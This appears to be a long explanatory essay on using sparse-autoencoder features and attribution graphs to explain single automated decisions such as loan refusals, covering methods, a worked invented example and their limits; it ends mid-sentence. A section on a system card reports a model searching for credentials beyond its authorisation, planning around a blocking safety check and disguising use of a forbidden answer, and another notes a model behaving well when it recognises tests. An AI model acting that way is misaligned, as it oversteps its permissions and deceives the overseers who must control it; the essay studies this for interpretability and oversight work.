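# Interpretability features as evidence for explaining individual automated decisions

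## How a model's activations are split into features, and how one output is explained with them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies how neural networks, such as the language model behind a chatbot, compute their outputs. Researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that splits those numbers into thousands or millions of components called features. Many features respond to something a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports features in a commercial language model for the Golden Gate Bridge and for bugs in computer code. Researchers developed SAEs to study models in general and still use them that way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) call them a valuable tool and present a new variant.

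Features could also help explain single decisions. When a model refuses a loan, rejects a job application or gives a harmful answer, the person affected, a regulator or a court may want to know why the model produced that output. A short list of named features, each with a number for how much it contributed to the output, could serve as the explanation if an auditor can rely on it. Its reliability depends on what goes into the list.

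### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then rewrite that list in turn, and the last layer scores every token that could come next. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation with n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so one can speak of directions in that space.

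In some parts of the network, each number in an activation is the output of a single neuron. Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an auditor who found one strongly active on a loan application would learn almost nothing from it.

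The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a very small network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

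The directions in a pentagon are not perpendicular, so when one feature is active, its neighbours appear faintly active too. This interference does little harm because rarely active features are seldom active together, and because the network's nonlinear steps filter out small amounts of noise. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger networks can represent far more features.

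Elhage and colleagues worked with synthetic data and thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A neuron can also become ambiguous without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron comes to represent two features. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build models whose neurons each represented one feature, but results like this led them to split up the activations of a finished model instead.

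### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Write h for an activation. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for each of m features, where m is much larger than n:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

W_e is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature. Each row works as a template: the better h matches it, the higher that feature's score. The learned offsets b_e shift the scores up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. What remains is z, the list of feature strengths, most of them zero. (Several versions subtract a bias from h first, which leaves the idea unchanged.)

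The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

ĥ = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

Here d_i is the direction of feature i in activation space, z_i is its strength on this input, and b is a fixed bias. The full set of features in one SAE is its dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

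The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. In the penalty, Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed TopK SAEs for language models. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths on each input, setting the rest to zero.

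Sparsity, often written L0, is the average number of features active at once. It is 16 out of 32,768 in the public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open research model (Li 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*). The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. These small numbers of active features make the method attractive to an auditor, because a person can read a few hundred candidate reasons, and automatic filtering can cut them to a handful.

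Neither term of the loss measures whether a person can understand a feature or whether the model uses it. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but would be useless for understanding anything. Training also starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and a different seed may produce a different dictionary.

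The reconstruction is never perfect. Call the leftover e = h − ĥ, the reconstruction error. Then

h = b + z_1 d_1 + … + z_m d_m + e

This equation holds for every SAE, however accurate, because e is defined as the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. An activation is therefore exactly the sum of its active features, a bias and an unlabeled error.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that e accounts for 1–15% of the variance of the activations in its SAEs. Li measured 6–17% on public TopK SAEs for two small models and 17–22% on a pair trained with the ReLU formula above. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs reportedly explain at least 65% of the variance, so e could account for up to 35%.

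These percentages are a poor guide to how much the missing part affects the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Another common measure compares this damage with the damage from deleting the layer's activation, which is so severe that almost any reconstruction scores well. The same SAE scored 98.2% on that measure.

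### From one output to a list of reasons

An analyst who knows which features were active still needs an attribution to explain the output. An attribution is an estimate of how much each feature pushed the model towards that output.

The analyst first chooses a single number to explain, the output score s. For language models this is often a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens: the logit of "refuse" minus the logit of "approve", say. The gradient of s with respect to the activation, written g, is a list of n numbers that gives the change in s for a small change in each entry of h. The product g · d_i (multiply matching entries, then add) is then the effect on the score of moving the activation one unit along the direction of feature i. The attribution of feature i is its strength times that effect:

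a_i = z_i × (g · d_i)

A feature gets a large attribution only if it was active and its direction matters for the score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, stress that this differs from using the gradient alone, which picks out directions that could push a model towards an output, including ones that were inactive on the input in question. Those inactive directions may be relevant to steering a model, but they should not be used to explain a past decision.

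Multiplying every term of the decomposition by g gives the full account:

g · h = g · b + a_1 + … + a_m + g · e

The reconstruction error therefore has its own contribution, g · e, in the same units as the features' contributions. An accurate explanation has to include it. Marks and colleagues treat error terms as components of the explanation alongside the features.

Going from a stored decision to a list of labelled reasons takes six steps, of which the first five broadly follow the procedure of Marks and colleagues:

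1. Retrieve the exact input and the exact version of the model, run the model again, and save the activation at the chosen layer for every token.
2. Put each saved activation through the SAE and record the active features, their strengths and the reconstruction error.
3. Fix the output score and compute its gradient, which takes one backward pass through the model.
4. Multiply strength by effect for every active feature, and add up each feature's contributions over the tokens.
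5. Drop every contribution below a chosen threshold.
6. Attach to each surviving feature its label, a short description that a person or a language model wrote beforehand, usually after looking at the texts on which the feature is most active.

Some methods also trace the attributions back to the input words. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) does this by following the gradients back through the SAE's encoder and the model's earlier layers, so that a reader can link a reason to a passage in the text.

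The threshold in step 5 affects how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for. Marks and colleagues set a fairly high threshold when they traced how Pythia-70M picks the right verb form across a relative clause, because they had to annotate every component by hand. This left 86 components, with a faithfulness of 0.21. That means the model kept only about a fifth of its performance when average values replaced everything outside the explanation, even on a task as simple as choosing between "do" and "does".

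#### How good the estimate is

The formula is a first-order approximation: it assumes the score changes linearly as a feature goes from its actual strength to zero. Ablation measures the feature's effect directly by subtracting z_i d_i from the activation, leaving the reconstruction error in place, and running the rest of the model to see how the output changes. Each feature needs a separate run, so researchers compute attributions first and ablate only the top candidates. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature in their worked cases and found a correlation of 0.8 between attributions and ablation effects.

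The approximation is inaccurate where the score flattens out. If several features each push the model hard towards refusal, the gradient at the actual input can be close to zero, even though removing those features would change the score a great deal. Dupre la Tour and Mossing identify this problem on the plateau of an S-shaped curve. They recommend refinements such as integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the baseline and the actual activation. Marks and colleagues used ten such points. They found that the simple formula's estimates were accurate for most of the network but too low in the earliest layers.

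A separate problem arises when an explanation chains features across layers into an attribution graph, which links early features to the later ones they affect. In a TopK SAE, a small change can move a feature above the cutoff or another below it, and a gradient computed beforehand misses this. Li zeroed single features in five public pairs of SAEs and found that the set of active features one layer later changed in 74–89% of cases. For one Pythia-70M pair, the standard graph's predictions of the new feature strengths had a median error of 74% of the true change. Reapplying the cutoff after the predicted change reduced the error to 12%, but the corrected strengths were worse at predicting the model's output on a verb agreement task. Li's result therefore gives more reason to distrust the links between features in such a graph than the formula for how one feature affects the final score.

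The attribution also depends on a baseline. The formula above compares a feature's strength with zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare it with the average over a large set of prompts, which measures the effect of a feature being more active than usual. The output score has a baseline too, because a difference between two logits explains why the model preferred one answer to a specific alternative. Templeton and colleagues noticed that with some alternatives, the attribution highlighted features broadly related to trivia questions or geography, with no obvious bearing on the specific answer.

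### An invented loan refusal

The following case is invented, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. A lender uses a language model to assess applications. The model gives each one a score and refuses the loan when the score exceeds 3.0. For one applicant the analysis comes out like this:

| Component | Strength | Effect per unit | Contribution to the score | Reported as a reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
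| "missed payment" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | yes |
| "postcode area" | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes |
| "short employment" | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | no |
| reconstruction error | – | – | 0.9 | no |
| Total | | | 4.4 | |

The total of 4.4 is above 3.0, so the model refuses. The lender reports only contributions of at least 1.0, so the applicant receives two reasons, "missed payment" and "postcode area". For simplicity, this example assumes that the bias contributes nothing and that the score is the exact sum of the contributions. In a real model, the contributions are estimates and may not add up to the score.

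Even in this simplified example, removing a feature listed as a reason does not always change the result. Without "missed payment", the score would be 2.4 and the applicant would get the loan. Without "postcode area", it would be 3.2, which is still a refusal. The "short employment" feature is twice as active as "postcode area" but contributes a quarter as much, because its direction barely affects the score.

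The reconstruction error contributes three times as much as "short employment". It falls below the threshold, and even if it were above, it has no label to print. It might contain part of "missed payment" that the SAE failed to capture, or a consideration nobody has thought of. The two reported reasons account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points.

The lender's settings can also change which reasons the applicant is given, even when the model and the decision stay the same. With a threshold of 1.5, the applicant would not be told about the postcode. The same would happen if the lender measured features against the average applicant, whose "postcode area" strength might be 1.0, because the contribution would then be only (1.5 − 1.0) × 0.8 = 0.4.

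### What an auditor may want to know

An auditor reading this list may want to know what the model represented, what influenced the output, or whether the decision was justified. People easily confuse these questions, but each requires different evidence.

Active features are direct evidence of what the model represented. If "short employment" is active at 3.0 and its label is right, the model carried information about the applicant's job history, though that information may not have affected the score. A missing feature is weaker evidence, because the model can have information that no feature in the dictionary matches. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They also note that a model can represent a concept through a combination of features. For example, a feature for large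 non-capital cities and one for New York State could together pick out New York City. So if an auditor searches a dictionary for "ethnicity" and finds nothing, the model may still use ethnicity.

A feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", the model must connect Bryant to his team, Los Angeles and California. Features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers had the largest effects when ablated, yet the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival instead, the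 California feature had little effect, as it should. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the method found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

A feature's statistical association with an output across many inputs is no safer a guide to its effect than its raw activity. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had Gemma-2-9B complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked features by how closely their activity tracked the right answer over many prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. They picked this example after the fact, but their overall results are consistent with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs,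 gradient-based predictions got the direction of a feature's effect right in 91–97% of ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe, here a simple statistical fit of the output to a feature's activity.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes three roles a feature may have. It may predict a sentiment, help someone steer the model towards that sentiment, or be part of how the model itself arrives at it. Each claim needs its own test, and only the last would make the feature a reason for the decision in the ordinary sense.

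An attribution cannot establish whether a decision was justified, however accurate it is. Even if it were certain that "postcode area" added 1.2 to the score, whether a lender may count a postcode against someone would depend on credit law, the lender's own policy and whether postcodes predict repayment at all, none of which is in the activation.

Deciding which features should count takes human judgement, as an experiment by Marks and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. On balanced test data, it was right about profession only 61.9% of the time. Attribution produced a list of influential features, but a person decided that gender should not count and marked the features irrelevant to profession. After the researchers removed those features,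 accuracy rose to 88.5%.

### Four views

Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. People who consider using features as evidence about single decisions fall into four camps, partly because they answer this question differently.

- Features are the model's own variables, and an auditor can cite them as reasons; the research closest to this view traces internal mechanisms step by step, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, do for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
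- Features are leads that need testing by other means, which is how Dupre la Tour and Mossing treat them when they take the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and then steer a model with each one, adding or subtracting its direction to see whether the behaviour changes.
- Current tests cannot tell learned features from random ones, a worry that draws on comparisons, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, in which randomised models got interpretability scores similar to those of trained ones in several settings.
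- People need reasons they can contest, such as an entry in their file that they can correct, and a description of the model's internals does not give them any.

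## The view that features are the model's own variables and can be cited as reasons

If a lender wrote its credit policy as an ordinary computer program, an auditor could find out why it refused an applicant by running the program on the application and reading the variables. They might show that the applicant had missed two payments and the limit was one. People who see features as the model's own variables think an auditor can read a neural network in much the same way. The network has variables too, but no programmer chose or named them, so researchers have to find them. Once they have, a statement such as "the missed-payment variable was high, and this raised the score" is a factual claim about a computation and can be true or false.

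The view has practical appeal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that the law requires decisions in mortgage assessments to be explainable, so these models cannot legally be used there while nobody can see inside them.

### Why an explanation could be right or wrong

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set out the philosophical case in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. On their Explanatory View, the steps a trained network takes between input and output are already an implicit explanation of the output. In their view, the network performs well on new data because training built structure into it, and researchers can look for that structure. They call the ideal description of this structure the network's ur-explanation ("ur-" is a German prefix meaning "original"). They contrast this with what they call the classical view, which treats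 the network as a kind of oracle whose predictions can be believed only on external grounds, such as its track record.

An explanation is behaviourally faithful to a model if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. More exactly, suppose an explanation E specifies what the activation s_i should be at each layer i of a model M. E is explanatorily faithful to M over a range of inputs D to the extent that each s_i closely matches M's actual activation x_i on inputs from D.

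Suppose a model refuses every applicant with a missed payment and approves everyone else, and in one town the people with missed payments are exactly the residents of three postcodes. The explanation "it refuses people from those postcodes" correctly predicts every decision in that town, but the model doesn't use postcodes. An applicant given that explanation would complain about the use of postcodes when the refusal was based on a missed payment.

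A complete print-out of a model's weights would match every step of its computation but explain nothing. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that a good explanation also compress what it explains by exploiting regularities. Features are meant to provide this compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe them as "unseen entities that we must posit and discover like subatomic particles", without committing to the SAE's picture of a feature as a direction. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts their definition and adds that meeting it requires splitting the model into meaningful components. The claim that SAE features are the right components needs separate evidence.

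Ayonrinde and Jaburi do say what would count as evidence. Adapting criteria from Jacqueline Harding, they hold that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it passes three tests, which for "missed payment" would go roughly as follows:

- Information: the pattern correlates with missed payments well enough for a probe to detect them.
- Use: removing that information makes the model worse at its task.
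- Misrepresentation: copying the pattern from a file with a missed payment into the run for a clean file makes the model more likely to treat the clean file as if it had one.

The argument that such variables exist comes from the philosophy of science. Physical theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from true, and many philosophers infer from this that electrons are real. The longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies this reasoning twice. First, a network that predicts well on new data probably contains structure that corresponds to the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations layer by layer, and those activations behave as representations should under intervention, the explanation probably approximates the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi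 conclude that people "ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that ur-explanations are unique.

The argument gives better support to the claim that the model has such variables than to the claim that only one set of them is correct. Two maps with different grids can both guide a walker to the right place without a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make several concessions that matter to an auditor. They accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics, and that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness. They also accept that every SAE assumes that few features are active at once and that each feature is a direction, and that a TopK SAE further assumes that weakly active features seldom matter.

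They also raise the possibility of "alien concepts", variables that a model relies on but no human could understand. They offer no argument for the hope that such concepts are few or unimportant. If that hope is wrong, a refusal could have a definite reason that nobody could explain to the applicant.

### How an attribution graph explains one answer

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such variables in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could produce the same output by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

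*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. The first step is to build a replacement model. A language model contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to replace the MLP layers. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of rebuilding its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

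A replacement model running on its own is a rough copy of the original model. The best one that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of test cases. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the reconstruction error at every point and freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

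An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of it on the target. This is the same strength-times-effect product as in an attribution to the final score, applied between features. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges (before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active), and a reader can follow the edges back towards the prompt. The trail stops at an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and no label.

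Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues can typically remove nine in ten nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. In one of their examples, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The researchers then grouped related features by hand.

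In the simplified Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the token "Austin". The model therefore does take the two steps. But the fuller graph also has positive connections directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the shortcut contributes to the same answer. A complete explanation of why the model answered "Austin" would mention both.

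All of this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model. To suppress a group of features, they set it to a negative multiple of its usual strength, which is a stronger change than removing it. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

| Change in the original model | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes; the model names other state capitals |
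| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens, "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. This last change is close to Harding's misrepresentation test, because the model answers as if Dallas were in California. It is the best evidence here for the view that features are variables, because the researchers named the features before changing their values, and the names correctly predicted the effect.

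Broader checks gave less clear results. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in the graph and the effect on the later feature of ablating the earlier one. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The tests in individual cases are also coarse, usually changing whole groups of features at once over whichever range of layers gives the largest effect.

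#### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The figure is their own rough estimate, based mostly on short prompts. If it held for loan files, a lender would lack a satisfying explanation for about three-quarters of its refusals.

Some of the failures would matter a great deal in automated decisions. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the method freezes and does not explain. A model that picks "approve" or "refuse" from a list of options could produce a graph with the same gap.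 In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can cause an output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and are suppressed by features for a familiar name. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were off.

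Even a successful graph can leave the reason for an output open to dispute. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to indulge certain known biases, including a fondness for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for the taught biases contributed only weakly to the answer, less than general recipe features did. Yet when they steered against the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". An auditor would therefore rank the bias low when ordering reasons by contribution, but at the top when asking what would have changed the answer.

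### Features in transcripts of unwanted actions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies features to behaviour that someone is more likely to want explained than a model's knowledge of the capital of Texas. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Early versions occasionally went beyond what users had authorised, and Anthropic used an ordinary SAE, trained on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model, to examine which features were active when they did.

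The researchers started from a list of concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find matching features. They added other features they noticed while reading transcripts, and in some cases used gradient attribution to find features that affected the output. To monitor training, they recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based system then sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

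Much of this work searches for concepts that Anthropic already had in mind. Such a search can show that a "deception" feature was active, but it does not rank everything that influenced the action, which is what an attribution is meant to do.

In one session, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in places it wasn't authorized to look. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active at the first unauthorized search and then strengthened, and a feature for unsafe or risky code peaked at the most intrusive proposal. Features for persisting after failure and for falling back on another method were active alongside them. Anthropic interprets this as some awareness that the actions were unsafe, but found no clear evidence of awareness that they were wrong. It speculates that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risk.

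In another session, a safety check blocked something the model was writing, and the model planned a way around it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of these. A separate tool that turns activations into sentences, and which can produce false statements, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong. If "policy violation" were listed as a reason, it would read like an admission of guilt, but the evidence supports only a description of the act.

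The timing of feature activity can also be evidence. In a third session, the model had instructions not to read certain records, but a search it wrote for another purpose returned the forbidden answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search. Features for cheating and for holding privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion followed as the model disguised its use of the answer. Anthropic infers that the model found the answer by accident. The inference is reasonable, but it rests partly on the lack of active worrying features, and a feature dictionary can lack the relevant one.

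#### What steering changed

Anthropic tested which directions affected behaviour by cutting transcripts off just before a destructive action and steering the model as it continued them many times. The candidates included SAE features that looked relevant from their labels, but the three groups with reliable effects were directions for emotions and personality traits, which the researchers had obtained without the SAE, by contrasting activations on different texts. Steering towards calm made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration, or towards caution and perfectionism, made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. An explanation built only from features that describe the action, such as "unsafe code", would have missed these influences.

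Steering with the features that do describe such actions had odd effects. In the session with the missing credentials, steering against "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model no longer considered searching and carried on by ordinary means. Steering towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, steering moderately towards such a feature made the unwanted action more common, while steering more strongly made it rarer.

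Anthropic's explanation is that these features encode both the idea of the forbidden action and its badness. At low strength the idea becomes more available to act on, and at high strength the badness triggers a refusal. In support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to "unsafe and risky code" were all negative and agitated, with "hateful" and "disgusted" at the top. The similarity was slight, though, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

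This is awkward for anyone who wants to print one number beside each reason. The loan table earlier gave "missed payment" a fixed effect of 0.5 per unit. If strengthening and weakening a feature both make an action rarer, the feature sits near the top of a curve, and the flat slope there could hide its influence from a simple gradient attribution, as a plateau does. (The steering results are averages over many runs, with the direction added at every token, so they do not give the slope for any single output.)

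Anthropic also reports that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Evidence about what a feature does in one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

### What the view has to show

Holders of this view need to show that the variables are the same whoever looks for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim of uniqueness concerns the ideal explanation, whereas an auditor has a dictionary trained by a particular team. Ameisen and colleagues made graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds of transcoder. Transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer kind merged these into features at the first layer. They also collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active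 on all twelve, and features became more specialised as dictionaries grew.

These differences may be harmless, since both Copenhagen graphs involve the same city. But if one team's dictionary has a "postcode area" feature and another's splits the same information into "rural address" and "rented home", the applicant gets a different reason from each team. Identifiability theory studies when data determine a single dictionary, and comparing separate training runs can test whether dictionaries agree in practice.

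Citing these variables as reasons also requires evidence that they caused the particular decision. Explanatory faithfulness is defined over a range of inputs, so an explanation that fits a thousand applicants well may fit the next one badly. The Dallas result is persuasive because the researchers intervened on the same prompt they were explaining. Researchers at OpenAI use features more modestly, comparing attributions between good and bad answers to decide what to test. Interventions also have limits, since an ablation can push a model into a state it would never normally reach.

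Failing to find a feature is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model. For a refused loan, the view would need support from at least two results. Changing "missed payment" in the original model's run on that applicant's file alone would have to alter the score as the explanation predicts. A second team using its own dictionary would also have to find the same variable.

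## The view that features are leads to be tested by other means

An auditor can instead treat a feature as a lead to be tested by other means. Suppose two teams have dictionaries that split the information about an applicant's address differently. The teams disagree about the model's variables, but both have reason to test the address. Either team could change the address on the application, run the model again and see whether it still refuses the application. If the model approves it, the address mattered to this decision, whichever dictionary the team used.

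On this view, a decomposition has to suggest good tests more often than guesswork would, and the tests have to be independent of it. The decomposition doesn't have to be unique, or even correct about what the model's variables are. Police can act on an anonymous tip in much the same way, because the evidence is what they find when they follow it up. An untested feature therefore counts for very little, however convincing its label.

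### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to understand models completely, for different reasons.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain the change at Google DeepMind. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to make any activation readable. It measured progress by how well an SAE rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be, or how a smaller error would affect anything the team wanted to do with the features.

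The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Results were similarly poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. Nanda and colleagues now recommend tying research to a "proxy task", an objective task on which success would convince the researchers that they had made progress toward their real goal. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those fail.

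Their leading example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) uses this in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an example of simple steering doing better than more complex methods. The evidence was the change in the model's behaviour, so the researchers did not need to know how it recognises a test.

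A commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers for a practical payoff steers them away from the most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that full reverse-engineering might work with more time, and they don't want everyone to stop trying. That dispute is about how to run a research field, and someone who wants to contest a refusal this month can't wait for it to be settled.

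At Anthropic, the pressure came from outside the research programme. Lindsey (2026), who also led the work that traced "Dallas" to "Austin", writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Over the past year, the team has turned to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

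Lindsey's reasons include a growing worry that people will miss problems if they only read what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to what a refused applicant wants to know.

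Only the DeepMind team's reasons are evidence about SAEs, and they count against some of what people hoped SAEs could do. Lindsey's reasons show that investigators need answers soon, but not whether features can supply them. But Nanda and colleagues still think SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody expected, which is enough for features to serve as leads.

### How OpenAI finds leads and tests them

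An earlier OpenAI method for finding the features behind bad behaviour compared a model before and after a training run that had gone wrong. Researchers picked the features whose activity had changed most and steered the model with each one. But a feature can become more active without causing the bad behaviour, and the comparison requires a closely related model that behaves well, which an auditor of a lender's model may not have.

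Dupre la Tour and Mossing find their leads with one model:

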